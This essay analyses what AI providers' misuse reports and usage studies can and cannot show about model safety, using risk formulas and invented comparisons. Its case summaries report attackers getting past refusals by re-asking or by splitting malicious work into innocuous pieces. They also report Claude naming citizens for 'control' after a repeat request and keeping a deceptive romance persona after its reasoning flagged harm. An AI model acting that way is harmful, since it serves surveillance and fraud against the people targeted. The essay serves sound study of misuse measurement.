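# What AI Providers' Misuse Reports and Usage Analyses Show About Harmful Use, and What They Cannot Show About the Models

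## Disposition, exposure and severity in expected harm

A large language model is a program that answers written requests. The companies that run these models for the public (the providers) publish a good deal about how people misuse them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, describe criminal and state-backed operations they have found among their users, count the accounts they ban, and study what their customers do with the models. Readers who compare these publications will want to know whether a provider that reports more misuse has a worse model.

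A model with more reported misuse may be more likely to help with harmful requests, but the reports alone give little reason to think so. Misuse here means deliberate use of a model for a purpose that the provider's policy forbids because it is harmful. How much misuse a provider reports depends on how many people use the model, what they want from it, how hard the provider looks, what it decides to publish, and how the model responds to harmful requests, which is the only one of these factors that is a fact about the model.

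### What the providers publish

A threat report is a provider's account of selected misuse operations that it found and stopped. OpenAI published its first, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, on 14 February 2024. Working with Microsoft, OpenAI had found five groups that it linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and had closed their accounts. The groups mostly wanted ordinary help with translating text, searching public sources and correcting code. OpenAI considered this consistent with earlier tests, run with outside security experts, in which GPT-4 gave attackers only limited help beyond what existing tools offered.

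That inference depends almost entirely on the tests. The translation requests show what five groups asked for, but a model's limits can be observed only when someone tries to exceed them.

OpenAI marked the second anniversary of its report series with *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), which notes that operators combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several AI models for different parts of one job. Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025 and another, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in September 2026.

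Providers also publish enforcement totals, which count actions such as bans. Anthropic, for example, has analysed 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking the cyber rules of its usage policy. Usage analyses classify or group large samples of real conversations and report only aggregates. Prevalence estimates give the share of users, conversations or messages that involve harmful use, which often includes conversations that may harm the user, such as those about suicide, as well as misuse. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest kind of disclosure. It reports the results of replaying past ChatGPT conversations with a new model, which comes close to measuring a standardised rate, meaning the rate of harmful responses on a fixed, common mix of situations.

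### The formula

Safety engineers usually treat risk as the likelihood of a bad event times its severity. For a model in public use, the likelihood should be split in two, because a harmful response requires both a person who asks for it and a model that complies.

Call the model's part its disposition: the probability that, in a given kind of situation, it gives a harmful response. Exposure is the number and mix of situations that the deployed model meets, which depends on its users, products, price and access rules. Severity is how much harm follows when the model gives a harmful response and somebody uses it. Then:

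expected harm = Σ_c N × q(c) × p(c) × s(c)

The sum runs over kinds of situation c, such as requests for a phishing email. Exposure consists of N, the number of interactions in the period, and q(c), the share of them that are of kind c. Disposition is p(c) and severity is s(c).

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) multiplies nearly the same factors to estimate the expected damages from copyright claims against a medium-sized platform that runs OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The model failed 0.6% of the copyright tests in a standard benchmark. The platform handles about 3.6 million queries a year, and about 1% of real queries look like attempts to get round a model's rules. That 1% is a stand-in, since not every such attempt concerns copyright. Perhaps 0.2% of infringements lead to legal action, with average damages of $31,591. The product is about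 $14,000 a year, though the paper claims only the order of magnitude. The 0.6% failure rate is not enough to determine expected harm, since the same model with a thousand times the traffic would face expected damages of about $14 million a year.

Disposition is a probability, and a single test can give a very inaccurate estimate of it and hide differences between models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without wording designed to get round their safety training. When each model answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 varied answers to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

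They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. This is a problem for the formula because, if "phishing requests" is one kind of situation, p(c) is an average over all the ways people phrase those requests. Two providers whose users phrase them differently could therefore record different dispositions for the same model. Finer categories reduce the problem but leave fewer cases in each.

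Scale matters separately. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, facing a million queries a day, will produce one such output a day on average, as Angell and colleagues point out. For some harms the average is the wrong thing to watch, because a single success would be a disaster. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore work with the chance of at least one harmful output in n queries. If query i has probability p_i of drawing one out, that chance is:

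1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

In the one-in-a-million case, the probability of at least one occurrence is about 63% over a day and 99.9% over a week. It rises because the model has received more queries, while the model itself stays the same.

Severity is the hardest of these quantities to attribute to a model. In October 2026, OpenAI rated a Russian influence campaign five, the second-highest level on a scale of impact, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. OpenAI had never rated an operation it disrupted so highly. But KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) states that the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. Much of the campaign's effect came from conventional deception. The operators claimed to have posed as a Peruvian education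 authority and persuaded schools to hold events about a Ukrainian nationalist, and news of one event drew a public response from a Polish member of the European Parliament. The rating describes the whole campaign and doesn't measure how harmful ChatGPT's answers were.

### From a request to a published figure

Outsiders see only the cases of misuse that providers publish, and publication is the last of several steps. Somebody makes a harmful request, the model complies or refuses, the provider's systems detect the exchange or miss it, staff decide whether to act, and the provider decides whether to publish the case. Anthropic describes its own later steps on its *Threat Intelligence* page. It says it detects and investigates the activity, attributes it to someone where the evidence allows, bans the accounts, improves its defences, and shares what it has learned "when relevant".

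For one kind of request, and counting only the requests that the model answered harmfully, the published number is:

published cases = N × q × p × d × e × u

The detection rate d is the share of true harmful cases that the provider finds, e is the share of detected cases that it acts on, and u is the share of acted-on cases that it publishes. If an outsider knows only that each rate lies between 10% and 90%, the product of the three could be anywhere from 0.1% to 73%. This 729-fold range doesn't include any uncertainty about N or q.

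Detection depends partly on luck and on how careless the users are. OpenAI found one job scam, which it named "Wrong Number", because the fraudsters happened to text one of its investigators (The Decoder, *ChatGPT scams range from silly money-making ploys to calculated political meddling*). In the Russian case, Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told KJZZ that the operators were caught partly because they used AI as a shortcut. A more discreet team making equally harmful requests might not have appeared in the report.

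Enforcement shifts the count from model responses to accounts. In its October 2025 report, also titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI described looking at "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". This is a sensible way to catch people, but one banned account may then represent thousands of harmful responses or none.

Providers deliberately select what they publish about misuse. Anthropic described the cases in its September 2026 report as the most notable and novel it had found and wrote that they "aren't typical misuse". CNA reported that OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts the Russian and Iranian campaigns of October 2026 had used.

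Refusals complicate matters further, because a provider can notice and ban someone whose request the model turned down. Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who wanted to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused to help plan the operation. The user later came back for help in polishing status reports on the same campaign, and the case went into OpenAI's report, refusal included. To allow for such cases, write d₁ for the detection rate among requests that the model answered and d₀ for the rate among those it refused:

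published cases = N × q × [p × d₁ + (1 − p) × d₀] × e × u

If the provider spots both sorts equally well, the bracket reduces to the common detection rate and p drops out. A count of that kind would come out the same for a model that refused every harmful request and for a model that refused none. (Real counts also contain false alarms, which call for a correction of their own.)

### Two invented providers

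The following figures are made up. They include only harmful responses, with no gap between detection and publication, and describe each model on its own, without filters.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Harmful requests (1 in 10,000) | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Share answered harmfully | 5% | 20% |
| Harmful responses | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Share detected | 50% | 10% |
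| Recorded cases | 2,500 | 200 |
| Recorded cases per million conversations | 2.5 | 2 |

Provider A's model is four times safer than Provider B's, and its investigators are five times better at detecting misuse. Provider A still looks worse because it has two and a half times as many harmful responses and more than twelve times as many recorded cases.

Dividing by size does not correct the comparison here. A still records more cases per million conversations than B, although the true rate of harmful responses to harmful requests is 5% for A and 20% for B. To recover the 5% from A's 2,500 recorded cases, a reader would need A's detection rate and its number of harmful requests.

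If severity is equal, the raw comparison correctly shows that A's service does more harm in total, so a regulator with one inspector to send might reasonably send them to A. But someone choosing which model to build a product on should care far more about B's 20%.

Yu and colleagues' estimates for American teenagers who talk to chatbots about mental health are close to a real example. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 fell below the study's standard for a good response equally often, 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for the OpenAI model, largely because the researchers put its platform's share of use at 59%, against 3% for Anthropic's. Dividing each burden by the estimated number of monthly interactions reverses the order, as it does for A and B, giving roughly 0.34 per interaction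 for the OpenAI model and 0.52 for Anthropic's. The inputs are survey proxies and assumptions, far too rough to rank the two models, and Yu and colleagues do not present the estimates as observed harm.

### The model and the product

People rarely meet a model bare. They meet a product, in which the provider may screen requests, block some responses and check who holds an account. So "disposition" can mean two things. If b(c) is the share of the model's harmful responses that the filters stop, then:

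p_product(c) = p_model(c) × (1 − b(c))

If Provider B adds a filter that stops nine in ten harmful responses, its product will respond harmfully to 2% of harmful requests, which is lower than A's unfiltered 5%. The underlying model's rate is still 20%, and a customer who reaches the model without the filter will get that rate. Account checks, by contrast, keep some people out or make them give up, which changes N and q but not p.

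Writers on AI safety disagree about whether to assess the model itself or the system in use. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, observe that traditional engineers assess a system in its context of use, whereas work on the most advanced AI models mostly considers the model apart from any application. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) treats a model's behaviour as a hazard and holds that the risk of harm depends on the application and its audience. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI safety is not a model property*, comparing building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. The Takaichi case lends them some support, since whether polishing a status report is harmful depends on what the report is about. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that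 some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. That seems right, but the disagreement may matter less for measurement, because a model's disposition is well defined once someone specifies the situations, even though it is not the same thing as harm.

Threat reports seldom let readers separate the two levels. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that its cyber cases all involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that it had found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos. It added that safeguards greatly reduce what Mythos can do in harmful cyber work. The safeguards may explain why Anthropic found none, but it could also have found none because the model itself refused more often, because fewer attackers had access to it, or because Anthropic missed the ones who did.

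## Threat-intelligence reports as collections of cases

Whether Anthropic missed attackers on Fable or Mythos depends on how its investigators find them. Anthropic lists four sources of leads: automated detection tools, the staff who enforce its policies, intelligence partners, and publicly available online material. Its September 2026 report includes examples of several. Internal detection systems flagged the account behind a Malaysian election-manipulation platform with about a thousand fake social media profiles. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led to a Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI led to a producer of fake grassroots tweets in Kenya.

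Tips help investigators, but they make the resulting cases a poor basis for counting misuse. They lead to people somebody already suspected, so misuse that no journalist or rival company is looking for is less likely to be found. They also create overlaps between the companies' reports. In October 2025 OpenAI recognised an influence operation in one of Anthropic's reports as the work of an actor it had banned the year before, so adding the two companies' cases together would count that actor twice.

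### How a case reaches publication

Owners of suspicious accounts often help investigators identify them. Members of three Iranian propaganda institutions used foreign phone numbers and VPNs (services that disguise where a connection comes from) to hide their location, but repeatedly told Claude their employers and job roles. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes workers in a Cambodian romance scam who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". People who don't reveal their employer are harder to identify and probably harder to write up, so the published cases likely overrepresent people who disclose such details.

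Access rules also create cases. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, among other places, so a scientist there breaks its rules by logging in. In May 2026 it banned two researchers who had used Claude to study venoms and toxins. The formal ground in both cases was their location, and researchers at a university in a supported country might have had much the same conversations without becoming a case. Anthropic's biological safety classifier, a program that screens conversations for dangerous content, had let most of the work through by design, because the same research could lead to painkillers or to poisons. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said of another of these cases that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon, according to The Next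 Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

Anthropic then chooses which cases to publish, and its preference for notable and novel ones affects the mix. It presents nine influence operations, six cases of conventional weapons work, five of biological research and one of fraud. These counts are very unlikely to reflect how common each kind of misuse is among Claude's users, since they would make biological misuse five times as common as fraud. Anthropic included the one fraud case because of its size. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented personas and talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks.

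The report comes closer to a proper count in one place. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate biology research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This search is more informative about exposure than the five case studies because it includes ordinary work, but it covers only a population that Anthropic already had reason to watch.

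### The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google series

Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI "disrupted and reported" over 40 networks, or about two a month. The figure excludes any network that OpenAI stopped without reporting it. It also counts a Russian-speaking malware developer with several accounts as one network, the same as a scam centre in Myanmar large enough to use ChatGPT to allocate desks and dormitory places.

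The number of cases in an individual report is an even weaker guide to the amount of misuse. OpenAI covered ten cases in June 2025, then seven in October and seven more in February 2026. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, covers two clusters of accounts. This 80% drop over a year probably reflects OpenAI choosing a single theme for the June 2026 report and having two cases that fitted it, rather than a fall in misuse of ChatGPT.

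In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had banned a single cluster of ChatGPT accounts. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) connects the cluster to an Israel-based think tank that used real researchers' names. The operators mainly asked ChatGPT for promotional posts and seem to have relied on copying for the think tank's articles. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports that OpenAI checked 36 of the articles and found that 34 came from elsewhere online.

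OpenAI's October 2025 report also includes a ratio, which is rare in reports of this kind. OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than they use it for scams. OpenAI gives this estimate of exposure twice without explaining how it arrived at it. "Up to" makes three the maximum, and "often" could refer to people, conversations or messages.

Requests to check for a scam are also much easier to recognise than requests that help carry one out. Someone who receives a suspicious text message asks whether it is a scam, while the scammer may ask only for a translation. If OpenAI recognised every request to check for a scam but only a third of the requests that helped carry one out, it would count three checks for every scamming request when the true ratio was one to one.

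The ratio also implies that people often use ChatGPT for scams. OpenAI says that people use it to spot scams "millions of times a month", which means at least two million. If the ratio is at most three and both figures count the same thing, people use ChatGPT for scams at least about 670,000 times a month. The report describes scam networks from only three countries.

Even in a sound ratio, each use would count the same, however many people it affected. One Cambodian operation used a single request to have ChatGPT translate an entire fake group chat among half a dozen invented investors. That translation could help deceive many targets, whereas a person who checks a suspicious message with ChatGPT mainly protects themselves.

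Anthropic's reports, by contrast, have expanded. The first, in March 2025, discussed one commercial influence network. The September 2026 report covers nine influence operations and six other areas of harm: cyber operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and distillation, which means training one model on another's answers without permission. This expansion does not show that misuse of Claude has grown as fast. Conventional weapons, for instance, are a new category in the report, and Anthropic developed new tests of its models' weapons skills alongside it and has recently introduced new classifiers for weapons-related requests. The category may be new because people started asking Claude for help with guided rockets in 2026, because Anthropic started looking harder, or both.

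Google's threat-intelligence group publishes a comparable series, with trackers in November 2025, February 2026 and May 2026. The May tracker also drew on incident response, the work of investigating break-ins for the organisations that suffered them. These investigations start from a victim, so they can find attackers who left no recognisable trace in any AI provider's records. They will still miss victims who never noticed a break-in or never asked Google for help.

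### Severity and the number of accounts

The Mali case shows that the number of accounts involved is a poor measure of harm. A single subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako working with the state intelligence service, relied on Claude for most of the engineering of a surveillance platform called Lakana 360. Anthropic says the platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards across all three of Mali's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, recognises people by voice when they change SIM cards, and flags those who use encryption. It can also generate an intelligence dossier on any phone number, and at the operator's request it does so without checking for a warrant.

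The case adds almost nothing to exposure, but its severity is very high. It also shows that a ban can be a weak remedy, because the platform runs local AI models on the service's own machines and kept working after Anthropic closed the account. The 25 million figure describes the system's coverage, and Anthropic does not say how many people the service has investigated or detained using the system.

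In one of the Iranian cases, two linked units used sixteen accounts to build surveillance tools, including a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times utility while it harvested users' identities from social networks. Anthropic associates the units with paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit belonged to an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. It also used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets, and the analysis named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

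In a separate Iranian case, one actor spread free Claude accounts over 16 single-user organisations to develop malware and phishing pages. The count is 16 in both cases by coincidence, but here it reflects a lone operator avoiding notice rather than two units of a security apparatus.

GTG-1002 is the best-known of the three cases. (GTG stands for "generative threat group", Anthropic's label for actors who abuse AI.) Anthropic's November 2025 report described a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. That percentage describes how the attackers divided the work between themselves and AI. Anthropic warned in 2026 against treating it as a measure of danger, since several of the most serious break-ins in its September report came from operations in which a human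 directed every step.

The same report claims that GTG-1002's way of working has "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". But Anthropic selected its cases partly for novelty, so a technique could appear in every class of attacker it investigated and still be rare among attackers in general.

The following cases from the September 2026 report show that the number of accounts is only loosely related to the scale of an operation. Anthropic rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from category one, for content confined to a single community on one platform, to category six.

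| Operation | Claude accounts | Scale that Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance platform, Mali | 1 | About 25 million SIM cards |
| Radio propaganda, Central African Republic | 1 | Daily broadcasts; category four |
| Fake grassroots tweets, Kenya | 1 | No real audience; category one |
| Surveillance units, Iran | 16 | 6,388 people profiled in a year, by the organisation's own claim |
| Fabricated news, Bangladesh | 29 | Videos on several platforms; category three |
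| Distillation by Alibaba | Over 3,500 | Over 151 million exchanges |

Among the rated influence operations, the one with the widest reach and the one with the narrowest each used a single account. The Bangladeshi operator who rotated through 29 accounts was one person. A tally of accounts across all seven areas would consist mostly of distillation accounts, because Chinese AI companies and the resellers they use create thousands of them.

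Who owns an account can be a poor guide to whether its use is harmful. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team that was building software for a swarm of attack drones, but the team used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. A French-speaking hacktivist broke into at least 14 political parties, media outlets and other organisations in a month-long campaign that relied entirely on stolen API keys (the codes that let a customer's software use Claude at the customer's expense). That activity would at first have appeared in Anthropic's systems to come from the keys' legitimate owners.

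The severity of misuse can vary even when the model's output stays the same. In February 2026 OpenAI described a content farm linked to Rybar, a Russian network, which used ChatGPT to write social media comments in batches. Some of the posts drew tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch drew almost none. OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. ChatGPT's disposition could not explain the difference, since the same model had written the comments for the same user.

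The evidence on severity is often weak as well. OpenAI's estimate that the Cambodian romance scam was taking thousands of dollars a day rests mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and scammers have reasons to inflate their results when reporting to supervisors. Ratings can also change. In 2024 OpenAI placed a Russian operation called "Stop News" in category three, largely because it seemed to have partnered with British websites. The French agency VIGINUM and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictitious, and OpenAI revised its assessment.

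### What the cases say about refusals

These reports often comment on a model's disposition. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests". That claim covers only outright requests. ChatGPT turned down the Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests, but it gave him working code when he asked for individual pieces that had legitimate uses, and he probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI calls such requests a "gray zone" and found no evidence that they gave attackers new capabilities.

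Anthropic reports both refusals and compliance. Claude refused to name real people as militants for the propagandist in the Central African Republic, who switched to stories based on anonymous sources. It also refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest for a user linked to the Chinese security services, but when the user asked again, it gave guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean close monitoring or a coercive summons. In a related case, it complied over many sessions without any intervention. Anthropic's account of the Malian platform mentions no refusals.

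The dating apps are the most instructive case. Claude stayed in character in practically every exchange that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. Anthropic points out that the operator's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and that neither the deception nor the payment scheme was visible from inside a conversation. So the failure could belong to two quite different kinds of situation. If the relevant situation is "a company asks for a romantic persona", Claude was doing something that many legitimate products do. If it is "a fraudster asks for help in deceiving lonely people", Claude complied almost every time. (In a few of the sampled exchanges Claude's written reasoning did identify the harm, and it continued anyway, which is harder to excuse.)

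Reports of refusals also do not clearly distinguish the model from its safeguards. In one sentence about the Iranian surveillance units, Anthropic says that Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and that "our safeguards" did not refuse many requests for surveillance software. In the Yemeni weapons case, Anthropic says only that its safeguards blocked many requests but not all.

### Why the cases give no refusal rate

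Anthropic gives a rough refusal rate for one case, that of the lone Iranian malware developer. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests. If that means exactly nine of ten requests, the sample is tiny. Even if the ten had been chosen at random, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The requests were far from a random sample, since they all came from one persistent person. He did better when he broke his project into small, harmless-looking tasks, which the nine-in-ten figure leaves out.

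The larger difficulty is that people whom a model refuses every time seldom become cases. They may give up, or go elsewhere, before they have done anything worth investigating. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that every would-be attacker makes ten requests, that the model answers each one harmfully with probability p, and that only attackers who get at least one harmful answer end up in the case files. The share of requests answered harmfully in those files will be:

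p / (1 − (1 − p)^10)

If a model answers 10% of harmful requests, the rate in its case files will be about 15%, and if it answers 1%, the rate in the files will be about 10%. The second model answers harmful requests one-tenth as often, but the rate in its files is only about a third lower, because the filter removes nearly all of the attackers the model stopped.

Actual selection is less strict than this. Anthropic began investigating research on the chikungunya virus in May 2026, when its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, and Anthropic believes the classifier blocked all the related exchanges. But a few such cases don't make the sample representative, since nobody knows how many other blocked users the investigators passed over. None of these providers publishes the number of harmful attempts, so readers can't calculate a rate from the reported cases.

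Anthropic did report the number of attempts in one case, in which an AI company trying to extract Claude's hidden reasoning sent over twelve thousand requests, each using a different technique. The vast majority failed, but the company used the techniques that succeeded in a larger attack. Even an exact success rate for the trial would have badly understated the larger attack's chances of success, because an attacker who can test many techniques can then use only the ones that worked.

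### The missing Fable and Mythos cases

Anthropic states that, apart from one distillation case, none of its misuse cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models. The report contains evidence for several explanations, which imply different things about the models, so this pattern alone does not show that Anthropic's strongest models are its safest.

Time is one of them. Misuse takes time to develop and more time to investigate. The cases date from December 2025 to August 2026, and Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5, its account of the model's testing, only in June 2026. But time can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 5 came out after Fable 5 and does appear in the report. A customer of an unauthorised reseller had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour.

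Restricted access probably explains much of the record for Mythos, which is not open to the general public. There was demand for models that were not available. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach a Claude model before its release. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed. That limited the model's exposure to misuse, but it is not evidence of how the model would have responded.

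There is direct evidence that Fable's safeguards mattered. The Chinese company Zhipu tried to use Fable in a campaign to copy the cyber skills of American models, but gave up after finding that Anthropic's safeguards were spoiling the results. Its employees switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, expressly because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker. A researcher working on bird flu continued with two of Anthropic's weakest models, which did not have the stricter biological classifiers. In both cases the safeguards protected the stronger model, and some of the activity moved to a weaker one. Because this evidence concerns Fable with its safeguards in place, it does not show how the model would be disposed to act without them.

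Anthropic may also have missed some misuse. The operators of the platform that served the chikungunya researchers used a service under which the provider keeps no record of the content of their traffic, and users of stolen keys hide among legitimate customers. Attackers skilled enough to get access to a restricted model might well be able to use either method.

The absence would mean more if Anthropic published the number of attempts. If none of n independent attempts gets a harmful answer, the true success rate is probably below about 3/n (a standard rule of thumb for 95% confidence). That limit would be about 10% for thirty attempts and 0.01% for thirty thousand. Both figures assume that Anthropic would notice every success.

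### GTG-1002 and the publishers' interests

Providers choose which cases to publish, and they have an interest in the choice. OpenAI's June 2026 report, for example, describes two clusters that produced posts blaming data centres for rising electricity bills and criticising American tariffs. OpenAI connected the tariff cluster to a network of X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. It put the activity in category one and found that most posts got little or no response. OpenAI, which builds data centres, still gave the subject its own fourteen-page report. It explained that the targeting of OpenAI and of data centres was significant because AI infrastructure is a foundation of American technological leadership. This doesn't make the findings false, but an equally ineffective campaign about another industry might not have received such a long report.

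Anthropic's interests are just as visible. In its report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese competitors of copying Claude, and in the biology section it concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for approved users. These positions may be sound, but a company in Anthropic's place would also find them convenient.

Critics made this complaint about the GTG-1002 report in 2025. They argued that Anthropic had a commercial interest in portraying its model as powerful, and that it had published too little technical evidence for others to check its claims. Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses and file names attackers used, so that other defenders can search their own records for them.

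The complaint about evidence is weaker now. In September 2026 Anthropic published indicators for many of its new cases, including domains, server addresses and the names of malicious programs. Outside work also supports some of the cases. Microsoft had described the methods of one Russian espionage group in July, and in 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories had documented a surveillance product much like the one Anthropic found a user building. The September report mentions GTG-1002 only in passing, so its indicators support that case mostly by making similar cases more credible.

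A good deal of the report makes poor advertising. Anthropic admits that Claude gave in when a user asked twice, that its safeguards missed work on surveillance tools, and that the operators of the chikungunya platform returned within days of being banned. Anthropic also says that none of the cyber operations depended on an entirely new technique, as OpenAI had said of its own cases a year earlier. A story about dangerous users still seems to advertise a capable product, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic would volunteer the failures.

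A server address can confirm that an attack took place and help a victim recognise it, but the indicators cannot settle the critics' main question, which is how much of the work Claude did. The evidence that AI did 80–90% of the work in GTG-1002 is in the attackers' conversations with Claude, which Anthropic holds.

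## A coded sample of 832 banned accounts

The conversations that Anthropic holds can support statistics as well as individual case histories. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) coded the activity of the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. They coded every account in the same way, so they could publish percentages. These are easy to misread, and at least one news site badly misread the most prominent one.

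### How Anthropic chose and coded the accounts

Anthropic summarised what each account had done, picked the attack techniques out of the summaries, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of such techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK has 14 "tactics", which are goals an attacker may have at some stage of a break-in, such as getting into a network or stealing data. Under each tactic it lists techniques for reaching that goal, such as phishing to get into a network.

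The coding produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques. The most common use was writing malware, found in 560 accounts (67.3%). Nearly as many (64.7%) disguised files or code, and 54.9% worked on getting past security software. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, or spreading through a network the attacker has already entered. About 80% misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can run commands as well as suggest them.

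These percentages describe only the 832 accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail to code. It banned other accounts for cyber misuse in the same year but does not say how many. Someone who has Claude Code work through an attack leaves a long trail of commands, which provides much more detail than two questions about a phishing page would. So the 80% may partly reflect which accounts were easy to code.

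The study also treats each account as one actor, although one person may run many, as the lone Iranian malware developer did. An observation does not necessarily mean that Claude gave a harmful response. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which used an earlier version of the same data, describes techniques that attackers "researched or used AI assistance in". Neither publication reports how many requests Claude refused, so the 13,873 observations are mainly evidence of what attackers wanted from Claude.

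### The ARiES score

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a three-part score from 0 to 100, called the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES).

| Part | Points | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clarity of intent, technical skill, intelligence about the actor, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | The model's capacity to enable the harm requested, and the riskiness of the interface |
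| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

The parts roughly correspond to the person, the model and the outcome. An expected-harm calculation multiplies such factors, whereas ARiES adds them. Guru and colleagues chose addition because they wanted to know which cases deserve defenders' attention, including those where one factor is missing or unclear. Their example is a novice who, while experimenting, accidentally gets an AI tool to produce a self-spreading exploit. Intent is close to zero, so multiplication would make the risk close to zero too, but Anthropic would still want to know about the case. They accept that the scores therefore do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

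Combining the scores is a bigger problem for anyone interested in the model. Suppose one account scores 30 for threat, 10 for vulnerability and 10 for impact, and another scores 10, 30 and 10. Both total 50, but the first belongs to a serious attacker whom Claude could barely help, and the second to a fairly harmless person whom Claude could help a great deal. Even the vulnerability score measures what the model can do, not how often it agrees to do it.

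Claude grades the actor's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools, and Anthropic's safety classifiers supply part of the impact score. To check how much the skill grade mattered, Guru and colleagues removed it. The top six accounts kept their order, and the rankings of all 832 accounts with and without the grade had a correlation of 0.96. This is reassuring about the ranking, although a total usually correlates well with the same total minus one component. The check does not show whether Claude graded as strictly in March 2026 as it had a year earlier.

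The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample, and Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk actor. But they also say it is among the activities their scoring weights most heavily, so some of the association may come from the scoring itself.

ARiES gives the most points for programmatic access and for tools like Claude Code, yet accounts that used only the chat interface received about the same scores as the others. Either the interface has little effect on the total score, or the chat-only accounts scored higher on other factors. If investigators looked closely at a chat account only when something else about it was alarming, that selection alone would explain higher scores on the other factors.

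The number of techniques an account used is no better a measure of danger. GTG-1002, the espionage group from the November 2025 report, scored 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attribute its score to the way it chained techniques with little human input, a behavior ATT&CK has no code for.

### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second six months. If the two halves contained similar numbers of accounts, an increase that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

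The rise is from low to medium. In the earlier version of the data, which covered 793 accounts over eleven months, Verizon reports that less than 1% (fewer than eight accounts) were in the high or critical categories. The size of the rise also depends on where Anthropic drew the line between low and medium. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points (an assumption, since the spread is not public), an average increase of about six points would raise the share from 33.5% to 56.1%.

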